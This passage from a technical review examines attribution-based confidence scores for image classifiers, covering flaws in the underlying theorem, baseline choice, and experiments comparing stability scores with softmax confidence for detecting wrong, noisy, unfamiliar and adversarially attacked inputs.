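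A tester could recover the uniform result by weighting the guided copies. In the example, uniform sampling picks a with probability 0.001 and guided sampling picks it with probability 0.5, so each copy that changes a gets a weight of 0.002. About half the copies fail, so adding up their weights and dividing by the total number of copies gives the correct failure probability of about 0.001. Measuring it to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384 guided copies, compared with about 384,000 uniform ones.

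The tester has to divide by the number of copies, not by the total weight, because the total leaves out the 996 ignored features. Dividing by the total weight would give a failure probability of 0.25. Every feature that can cause a failure must also have a non-zero attribution, or the guided samples will never include it.

### Is the score conservative?

Jha and colleagues call their score a conservative estimate, meaning that it should err on the low side. It does in the worked example, where it is 0.5 instead of 0.75, but it doesn't err low in general.

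Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when max(a, b) − 0.5 is above 0, and the input is (1, 1). The two features play the same role, so each has an attribution of 0.5. Setting either one to 0 leaves the maximum at 1 and the decision unchanged, so the ABC score is 1 if each copy changes one feature. But setting both to 0 changes the decision, so a tester who set each feature to 0 with probability one half would get a conformance of 0.75.

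Drawing separately for each feature helps only when there are few features. If the classifier takes the maximum of ten features, each changes with probability 0.1, so all ten change together in only one copy in 10 billion. This redundancy is common in photographs, where any one of several parts can be enough to identify an object. Masking the top features in growing groups, as in the related paper, finds this failure.

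Bloomfield and colleagues make the narrower claim that the score is conservative compared with changing every feature with equal probability, if the attributions are accurate. This claim can also be false, even for a linear classifier, whose attributions are exact.

Suppose a is a bright pixel with the value 1 and b is a dark pixel with the value 0.1. The classifier answers "yes" when its score, a + 5b − 0.75, is above 0. Here the score is 0.75, and the attributions are 1 for a and 0.5 for b. Setting a to 0 changes the decision, but setting b to 0 doesn't. Guided sampling picks pixels in proportion to A_j/x_j, which is 1 for a and 5 for b, so it picks b five times out of six. The ABC score is therefore 0.83, compared with 0.5 under uniform sampling.

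The ratio measures the effect of changing a feature by one unit, but the algorithm changes feature a by 1 and feature b by only 0.1. For a linear score, the effect of replacing a feature with its baseline value is A_j itself. Sampling in proportion to |A_j| would pick feature a two-thirds of the time and give a score of 0.33.

The score can also be too high because the attributions refer to a single logit, but the decision depends on which logit is largest. Suppose the "cat" logit is 3.5 + a and the "dog" logit is 5 − 2b. At (1, 1), "cat" wins by 4.5 to 3. Setting b to 0 raises "dog" to 5 and changes the decision, but b has no effect on the "cat" logit, so its attribution is zero. Guided sampling therefore changes only a. Setting a to 0 lowers "cat" to 3.5, which still wins, so the ABC score is 1. A tester can avoid this by computing attributions for the difference between the winning logit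 and the runner-up.

### The theorem behind the ratio

The ratio A_j/x_j comes from Theorem 1 in the paper by Jha and colleagues, where it approximates the slope ∂F/∂x_j, the sensitivity of the output to feature j near the input. They assume that the baseline is zero and that the attributions satisfy completeness and are "dominated by the linear term".

The proof starts by applying completeness to the input x and to a neighbour x′. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the baseline:

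$$F(x') - F(x) = \sum_k \big(A_k(x') - A_k(x)\big).$$

Jha and colleagues then consider a neighbour that differs only in feature j, and conclude that the slope of F equals the slope of that feature's attribution, ∂A_j/∂x_j. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients defines the attribution as

$$A_j(x) = x_j\,G_j(x), \qquad G_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha,$$

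where G_j is the average slope along the line from the baseline to the input. By the product rule,

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial x_j} = G_j(x) + x_j\,\frac{\partial G_j(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

They drop the last term, which contains the second derivative of F. What remains is G_j, which equals A_j/x_j.

Dropping that term is the main weakness. Jha and colleagues ignore higher-order terms elsewhere in the proof because they only consider close neighbours. That is reasonable for terms that contain the square of the change in a feature, which become negligible when the change is small. But the dropped term contains x_j, the feature's full value, so it stays the same size however close the neighbour is.

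The error can be as large as the term that Jha and colleagues keep. This happens with the score min(x, 1) from the earlier example by Sundararajan and colleagues, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the attribution is 1, so the ratio of attribution to input is 0.5, but the slope is 0. The dropped term is therefore −0.5.

The proof has a second gap, which also appears when F is a product. Changing feature j can alter the attributions of other features, and the slope of F includes all those changes. For the score ab at (1, 1), the slope with respect to a is 1, but each feature has an attribution of 0.5, so the ratio for a is 0.5. The other half of the slope comes from the attribution of b, which rises as a does. The dropped term does not cause the difference, because the second derivative with respect to a is zero.

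The theorem is exactly true for some networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, study networks in which multiplying every input value by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Removing the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, gives many common networks this property. With a baseline of zero, the slope is the same all along the line from the baseline to the input, so A_j/x_j equals the slope at the input. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the bias terms reduced accuracy surprisingly little in two applications.

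They also prove, more generally, that if doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^k, the ratio is the slope divided by k. For example, the score ab has k = 2. Since every ratio is too small by the same factor, ABC's sampling probabilities are still proportional to the slopes. The score min(x, 1) doesn't belong to either group, because a network needs bias terms to level off at 1.

### Does the method need the theorem?

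A reviewer of the paper by Jha and colleagues called Theorem 1 "suspicious". Integrated Gradients was designed partly to give large attributions to features whose slope has fallen to zero, so its attributions can hardly measure the slope. After reading the response to the reviews, the reviewer said the problem probably came from the dropped second-derivative term.

Jha and colleagues present the same property as an advantage, because A_j/x_j doesn't vanish when the ordinary slope does. The slope of min(x, 1) is 0 at x = 2, so a method that chose features by their slope would never pick x, even though setting x to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Multiplying the ratio of 0.5 by the distance of 2 predicts this drop exactly. This is a good reason to use Integrated Gradients in a check that replaces features with their baseline values. But the ratio is useful here because it differs from the slope,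 which is the opposite of what the theorem states.

The reviewer also thought the method did not need the theorem. The reviewer argued that if the method for scoring importance is good, people will accept that unimportant features are unlikely to change the output, even if there are exceptions. That seems right as a defence of the algorithm, but only experiments can show how good the attributions are.

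Bilodeau and colleagues give a reason for caution, since their theorem means that a feature with zero attribution can still affect the output. They cite an analysis of clinical trials that assumed eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival. Jha and colleagues make a similar assumption about features with low attributions.

How much this matters depends on the kind of change. The earlier score x(2 − x) has an attribution of zero at x = 2. Replacing x with the baseline value leaves this score unchanged, but raising or lowering x slightly changes it. ABC might therefore report a stable decision even though small changes to a feature it never samples would alter that decision.

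### The choice of baseline

For simplicity, Jha and colleagues use an all-zero baseline, so the baseline image is black when 0 means black. Replacing a black pixel with black does nothing, so ABC can't test changes such as adding the bright strokes that turn a 3 into an 8.

The formula is also undefined at black pixels, where A_j and x_j are both zero and the ratio is 0/0. A programmer could set the probability there to zero, or use the average slope G_j, which the ratio approaches as the pixel gets darker. With the second option, the sampler would sometimes pick black pixels, producing copies that are identical to the original and always count as agreement.

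*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that attribution maps with a zero baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects. It also considers random noise as a baseline, but notes that a noise image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. Both conditions matter because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope to give it an "elephant" score of zero, and attributions measured against that image would partly reflect the alteration. They consider both black and noise images suitable, and say black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

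*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a more basic problem. Most networks cannot leave a feature out, so a baseline value has to stand for "missing". But that value can also carry real information, as when a black pixel is part of a black cat. The paper calls zero a reasonable but arbitrary baseline.

A different baseline also requires a different formula. If feature j has baseline value b_j, the line from the baseline to the input covers a distance of x_j − b_j in that feature, so the average slope is A_j/(x_j − b_j). The published algorithm still divides by x_j. With a grey baseline of 0.5, a nearly black pixel with value 0.01 and average slope 1 has an attribution of −0.49. Dividing by 0.01 gives −49 instead of 1, so the sampler would pick this pixel 49 times as often as it should.

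Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that if the network gives the input and the baseline the same label, replacing features may never change the decision, even if the input is unlike the training data. A tester can check whether the labels match by running the network once on the baseline. The researchers doubt that ABC would detect an unfamiliar input in a region where the network's decisions are stable, and recommend a separate check for inputs from outside the intended environment.

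### Masked images may be unlike anything in the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that when a test alters highly ranked pixels, its result can be hard to interpret. A photograph with hundreds of black dots is an unusual image, so if the network changes its decision, the cause may be either the loss of important pixels or the dots themselves.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) suggests that the problem is serious. A ResNet and a vision transformer changed their predictions on example photographs when the researchers deleted random pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the average colour, although most of the content was still visible. The researchers also removed 10% to 50% of the pixels in order of attribution, using four networks and several attribution methods. When they removed pixels by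 deletion, the results on all four networks were often hard to distinguish from those for randomly chosen pixels.

They suspect that scattered pixels cause more problems than compact areas. Tests based on deletion, blurring or average colour ranked SmoothGrad, whose top pixels lie all over the image, as the best attribution method for convolutional networks. In their own test, methods that mark larger regions did better. ABC chooses pixels individually, so its masks are probably scattered too.

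An alternative uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to fill the most important patches with content that suits the class the network ranks second. The attribution method gets credit only if the network switches to that class. This produces more natural images, but it is designed to change the network's decision, so it doesn't estimate how often random changes would do so.

Tabular data has a similar problem. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to five numerical features of US census records. About 73% of the altered records were physically impossible, with values such as a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between the features didn't help. Resampling from similar real records keeps the values realistic, but it requires the training data, which ABC's intended user doesn't have. A zero baseline avoids negative values but can still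 create a record of a person aged 0 who works 40 hours a week.

A tester can measure part of this effect by masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels. If 50% of guided copies and 95% of random ones keep the decision, the highly ranked pixels matter more than most. If only 52% of the random copies keep it, the low ABC score mainly shows that the network is sensitive to masking.

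## How well do conformance scores detect wrong answers?

On ordinary test images, conformance scores are worse at detecting wrong answers than softmax confidence, which takes only one run of the classifier. They do better on some noisy images and on images altered by a simple attack. Most of this evidence comes from scores based on mild edits. The 2019 experiments on attribution-based confidence (ABC) found lower scores on unfamiliar and attacked images, but did not measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

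### The 2019 experiments on ABC

Jha and colleagues computed ABC scores, the fraction of attribution-guided copies that keep the original decision, for a network trained on MNIST digits. They also gave it images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and letters from notMNIST. The network can only output a digit, so all its answers on these images are wrong.

Conformance scores were above 0.85 for 70% of the MNIST digits, 19% of the clothing images and 26% of the letters. Rejecting everything below 0.85 would exclude 81% of the clothing and 74% of the letters, but also 30% of the digits. Networks typically classify about 99% of MNIST digits correctly, so they would have got nearly all of the rejected digits right.

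Jha and colleagues also rotated digits by up to 50 degrees and found that accuracy and ABC scores fell together. This doesn't establish that the scores detect wrong answers, because they might have fallen equally for right and wrong answers. The scores would then reflect the angle of rotation without showing which answers to distrust.

The other experiments used attacks on ImageNet photographs. ABC scores were lower on photographs altered by four digital attacks: DeepFool, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step. Scores were also low for most of the successful attacks on 1,000 photographs to which the researchers had added a patch designed to make the network answer "banana", "toaster" or "baseball". On the clothing and letters, the attribution method DeepSHAP did slightly better than Integrated Gradients, which did better than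 plain gradients.

In a related paper that gives more exact figures for attacks, Jha and colleagues masked the 0.4% of pixels with the highest attributions and counted how often the network's label changed.

| ImageNet photographs | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 33% |
| FGSM, three strengths | 71% to 76% |
| PGD | 71% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97% |
| Toaster patch | 98.1% |
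| Baseball patch | 99.2% |
| Banana patch | 99.7% |

The last three rows include only the images on which the patch worked (376, 747 and 347 of the 1,000). In a test of several patch sizes, the same masking changed the labels of nearly 80% of patched images, and smaller patches were easier to detect.

The first row implies many false alarms for a detector that treats every changed label as an alarm. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 carries a patch and the detector catches 99% of those. It also raises an alarm on a third of the clean photographs, so only about 0.3% of its alarms are for patched photographs. Masking fewer pixels reduces the false alarms, but masking only 0.1% of the pixels still changed the labels of 18% of the clean photographs.

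These experiments also lack a comparison with randomly chosen masks. DeepFool images lie just past the decision boundary, so many kinds of disturbance can undo the attack. In Raj's tests, plain random sampling at a suitable radius recovered the right label for more than 90% of DeepFool images.

### What is missing from these results

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Jha and colleagues asked how well the conformance score would identify misclassified examples, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows the trade-off between catching wrong answers and rejecting right ones as the user moves the threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 for guessing.

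For example, suppose two right answers score 1.0 and 0.8, and two wrong ones score 1.0 and 0.5. Of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in two, lower in one and the same in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

The published paper reports no AUROC. Its figures for the 0.85 threshold give one point on the ROC curve for digits against clothing, which is consistent with any AUROC from 0.57 (poor) to 0.94 (good). Even a precise AUROC would measure how well ABC detects unfamiliar images, not mistakes on familiar ones. A baseline was available for both tasks, because Hendrycks and Gimpel had published ranking results using softmax confidence in 2016.

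Jha and colleagues also don't state how many copies they used for each score, so readers can't tell how much of the spread in the published scores is sampling error. If 85 of 100 copies keep the decision, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.76 to 0.91. If 850 of 1,000 do, it runs from 0.83 to 0.87.

The only comparison with calibrated confidence is one plot for digits rotated by 50 degrees. Calibration uses labelled examples held back from training to adjust the network's confidence until it matches how often the network is right. One method, Platt scaling, fits a simple model that turns logits into probabilities. After seeing the response to the reviews, a reviewer noted that Platt scaling also seemed to give lower confidence to unfamiliar images, and wasn't convinced that ABC did better. The reviewer added that most users have held-back data anyway.

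A user without calibration data can still rank answers by raw softmax confidence. Calibration matters if the user wants to read a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, but it matters much less for ranking, because temperature scaling leaves the order of the answers almost unchanged. Choosing a threshold for rejecting answers requires some labelled examples, whether the score is softmax confidence or ABC.

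### Later uses of ABC

Bloomfield and colleagues include ABC in their safety-argument templates as a possible guard, a component that monitors a machine-learning system and triggers a safe response when the system's decisions look doubtful. They like that ABC doesn't need recalibrating after engineers retrain the network. They describe two measures of a guard's performance that are more direct than AUROC. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the system gets wrong with a score above the threshold, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share it gets right with such a score. Both rates matter because a guard that rejects every input has no remaining errors but is useless.

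Roy, Chergui and Verikoukis (2022), in *TEFL*, use a version of ABC to train neural networks that allocate computing capacity in future 6G mobile systems. Their score is the fraction of altered inputs for which the predicted allocation stays within an agreed range. Operators plan to divide 6G systems into slices, which are virtual networks for different services such as video or web browsing. Training must satisfy a minimum score of 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the slice. In the paper's simulations, the trained networks scored above 0.90.

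A high score is weak evidence that a network is trustworthy if the network was trained to score highly, since a network whose output doesn't depend on its inputs could also score 1. The printed formula also appears to be wrong, because it counts any prediction that is above the lower limit or below the upper one, which includes every number. The simulations presumably used a stricter rule.

### Six mild edits against softmax confidence

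Kalita and Singh provide the fullest recent test of whether stability helps to detect wrong answers. They ran 201 evaluations, using the six mild edits described earlier: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines two quantities with equal weight:

$$C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12(1-D).$$

S is label stability, the fraction of edits that keep the label. D is the average change in the network's largest class probability. If an image keeps its label under five of the six edits and its confidence changes by 0.10 on average, its consistency score is 0.87.

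The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Networks | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen networks of various designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
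| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

A frozen network keeps the weights it learned from ImageNet, and only its last layer is trained on the new task. For frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score detected wrong answers less well than softmax confidence on all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by an average of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The gap was smallest for fully trained networks, at 0.016, but even there the consistency score did better in only 3 of 42 evaluations.

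The same reviewer had suggested measuring how much accuracy improves when the classifier abstains on its least confident answers. Kalita and Singh report a measure of this kind, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. For the frozen convolutional networks, this average was 5.5% with softmax confidence, 7.1% with the consistency score and 11.5% with label stability.

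The consistency score also takes far more computation, with a measured slowdown of between 8 and 15 times.

Label stability is the closest of these scores to plain conformance, and part of its weakness comes from ties. Six edits allow only seven possible values, and many images keep their label under all six. If 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones are completely stable, more than half of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ties. The AUROC then can't exceed 0.67, even if the score perfectly ranks the answers that aren't completely stable. Counting more random neighbours would break some of these ties. The consistency score breaks them by including the change in confidence, which probably explains much of its lead over label stability.

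A second check would be most valuable for wrong answers given with high confidence. Kalita and Singh therefore looked separately at answers with a softmax confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 images per run, including 15 errors. Label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, no better than guessing. The consistency score reached 0.692. The logit margin, which is the winning logit minus the runner-up and needs no extra runs of the classifier, reached 0.773.

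On the fully trained networks, raising all six edits to the highest of five strength levels made the consistency score worse at detecting wrong answers, lowering its AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

Averaging outputs over altered copies did beat softmax confidence for the fully trained networks. Kalita and Singh averaged the class probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, which gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original image alone. For the thirteen networks of various designs, averaging only matched softmax confidence at 0.865, while counting how often the copies agreed on a label reached 0.742. So if a user can run the network several times per image, averaging the outputs seems better than counting agreement.

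### Why some wrong answers are so stable

The retinal scans showed that a network can be stable and wrong when the training data contain too few examples of a class. Kalita and Singh reproduced this effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a frozen ResNet-18 with only 2% of the usual bird and cat images, then tested it on equal numbers of every class. It recognised 9% of the birds and cats, but its label stability on those images was still 0.82, compared with 0.87 after training with all the usual bird and cat images. Correcting the outputs for the true class frequencies removed most of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

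### A label flip requires a small margin or a large change in the logits

Kalita and Singh explain their results with an inequality that links label flips to the logit margin. Let γ be the margin on the original image and let Δ be the list of changes that an edit makes to the logits. If w is the winning class, another class j can overtake it only if j gains at least γ on w. Therefore

$$\gamma \;\le\; \Delta_j-\Delta_w \;\le\; |\Delta_j|+|\Delta_w| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2,$$

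where the last term is √2 times the Euclidean length of Δ.

Suppose "cat" has a logit of 5 and "dog" has 3, so the margin is 2. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 1 and raises "dog" by 1. Its length is the margin divided by √2, or about 1.41. An edit that moves the logits by a length of 1 therefore can't change the label, whichever logits it affects.

The inequality holds for any classifier that picks the largest logit and for any change to the input. Whether an image keeps its label depends on the margin and on how the logits move. The original run gives the margin, so additional runs can only add information about how the logits move.

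### When is a stability score redundant?

Softmax confidence can't distinguish a correctly classified photograph from a misclassified one when both produce identical logits. Running the network on edited copies helps only if the edits tend to change the two photographs' logits differently.

Kalita and Singh turn this into a precise condition. Let z be the original logits and let S and D be the two stability measures. If the logit changes are independent of correctness once z is known, then

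$$P[\text{correct}\mid z,S,D]=P[\text{correct}\mid z].$$

In that case, no score that uses S and D can rank answers better than the best possible score computed from z alone.

To see whether the condition roughly holds, they divided the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they tested whether the size of the logit change separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for logit change averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5 in only 37 of the runs. For label stability, it was 0.535. Adding both measures to a model that already used the margin raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

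This also answers part of the objection about ties. The size of the logit change is continuous, so it has hardly any ties, yet it was almost useless for detecting wrong answers among images with similar margins. So more edits of the same kind would probably not make label stability useful.

The condition compares stability with the best possible use of the logits, and softmax confidence may not be the best use. So a score could beat softmax confidence even when the condition holds. This may explain why averaging over mirrored and shifted copies worked. The condition may also not hold for those copies, since mirroring and shifting were not among the six edits. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

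Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a similar redundancy in a different family of scores. They measured how unusual an image's features were, meaning the numbers a network computes just before the logits. Comparing these features with those of training images from the predicted class, instead of all training images, improved error detection by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC when they used the score alone. When they combined the score with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

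The CANARY method keeps only the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. It then measures how far this remainder is from that of correctly classified training images of the same class. Combined with softmax confidence, it matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests with altered or unusual images. The gains were largest for networks whose confidence ranked answers poorly, but they can be small. On two versions of the same network, they were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. Unlike ABC, CANARY requires the training images.

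### A no-flip certificate from one run

The inequality can also guarantee stability without running the network on any edited copies of a new image. The tester first takes a set of calibration images, which don't need labels, and applies all six edits to each one. For every calibration image, the tester records

$$R=\sqrt{2}\,\max_k\|\Delta_k\|_2,$$

where Δ_k is the change in the logits under edit k. An image with a margin above its own R can't flip under any of the six edits.

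With 1,000 calibration images and a permitted risk of 5%, the tester sorts the values of R and uses the 951st smallest as a threshold. A new image gets a certificate if its margin is above the threshold. If a certified image still flips, its own R must also be above the threshold. This happens at most 5% of the time when the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. Statisticians call this conformal prediction.

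| Permitted risk | Images certified | Images certified that then flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% |

The last column gives percentages of all images, as the guarantee does. At a permitted risk of 5%, 23.2% of images were certified, so the guarantee alone would allow about one certified image in five to flip. In the experiments, fewer than one in 1,000 certified images did. The observed rate stayed within the permitted risk in all 84 runs.

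At 5% risk, 1.2% of images received a certificate for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. The networks classified 98.9% of certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. This difference is expected, because the certificate selects images with large margins, and the margin is itself a good confidence score.

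The certificate covers only the six edits used in calibration, so the classifier may still fail elsewhere in the neighbourhood. The certificate can also fail if new images differ from the calibration images. When Kalita and Singh applied thresholds from clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones, at most 0.8% of them got a certificate, although none of those images' predictions flipped.

### Noisy and attacked images

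The redundancy condition should fail when something has distorted the original logits, because an edit may then undo part of the distortion. Kalita and Singh found this with noise when they tested the fully trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. Averaged over all 19, the consistency score was still slightly behind softmax confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835. But on the four kinds of noise, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

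Blur was the most useful edit on noisy images. A score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise probably caused the original label. The networks' average confidence on these images was 38 percentage points above their accuracy.

This advantage is hard to use in practice because the user has to know what kind of corruption to expect. When Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine confidence and stability, using labelled images with the same corruption as the test images, the gain on noise was 0.13. The gain fell to 0.067 when they trained it on other kinds of noise and to 0.009 when they trained it on clean images.

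Attacked images are the clearest exception. Before running the experiment, Kalita and Singh predicted that stability would work better than confidence on these images. They used PGD to change each colour value by at most 2, 4 or 8 of its 255 steps. The table shows the AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked images usually looked more trustworthy than clean ones.

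| Largest change per value | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability | Movement of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

PGD makes the network very confident in the wrong class, so attacked images usually get higher confidence than clean ones. At 8/255, this happened in about 98% of pairs of one attacked and one clean image. A user who knew about the attack could treat very high confidence as a warning, but that rule would also reject the most reliable answers on clean images.

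The last column measures how far the six edits move the network's features. It was the best score at every attack strength, so counting label changes seems to discard useful information from the same runs. An attacker who accounts for the check can weaken it, but the attack then succeeds considerably less often.

The consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting unfamiliar images. Kalita and Singh gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers and images from CIFAR-100, which contains different classes of object. The consistency score separated the house numbers from ordinary CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.890 for softmax confidence. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.844 and 0.853. These results weaken the case that low stability is a special sign of unfamiliar input, although a score based on the noise edit alone reached 0.910 on the house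 numbers.

### Does this apply to ABC?

Applying Kalita and Singh's results to ABC is an inference, because their six edits are neither random samples from a ball nor attribution-guided masks. The margin inequality does apply to ABC, because it covers every change to the input. Replacing features with baseline values can change the label only if it moves the logits far enough to overcome the margin. An ABC score therefore depends partly on the margin, which is already available from the original run.

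The rest of the score is useful only if the masks move the logits of right and wrong answers differently when their margins are the same. A difference is plausible because ABC chooses its masks using the network's own attributions. Masking the top features could move the logits much further when a decision depends on a small patch than when it depends on a whole boat. The patch experiments fit this explanation, and on attacked images ABC may well add information that confidence lacks. But ordinary mistakes often involve no such patch. A network that has seen too few birds may use the whole bird to reach the wrong label, and masking a few pixels would then leave that label unchanged.

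A simple, direct test would be to compute ABC scores for a few thousand labelled images, group the images by logit margin and measure ABC's AUROC within each group. Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much the attributions contribute. If ABC's AUROC within the groups were close to 0.5, as it was for the mild edits, the extra runs would add almost nothing to softmax confidence on ordinary images.
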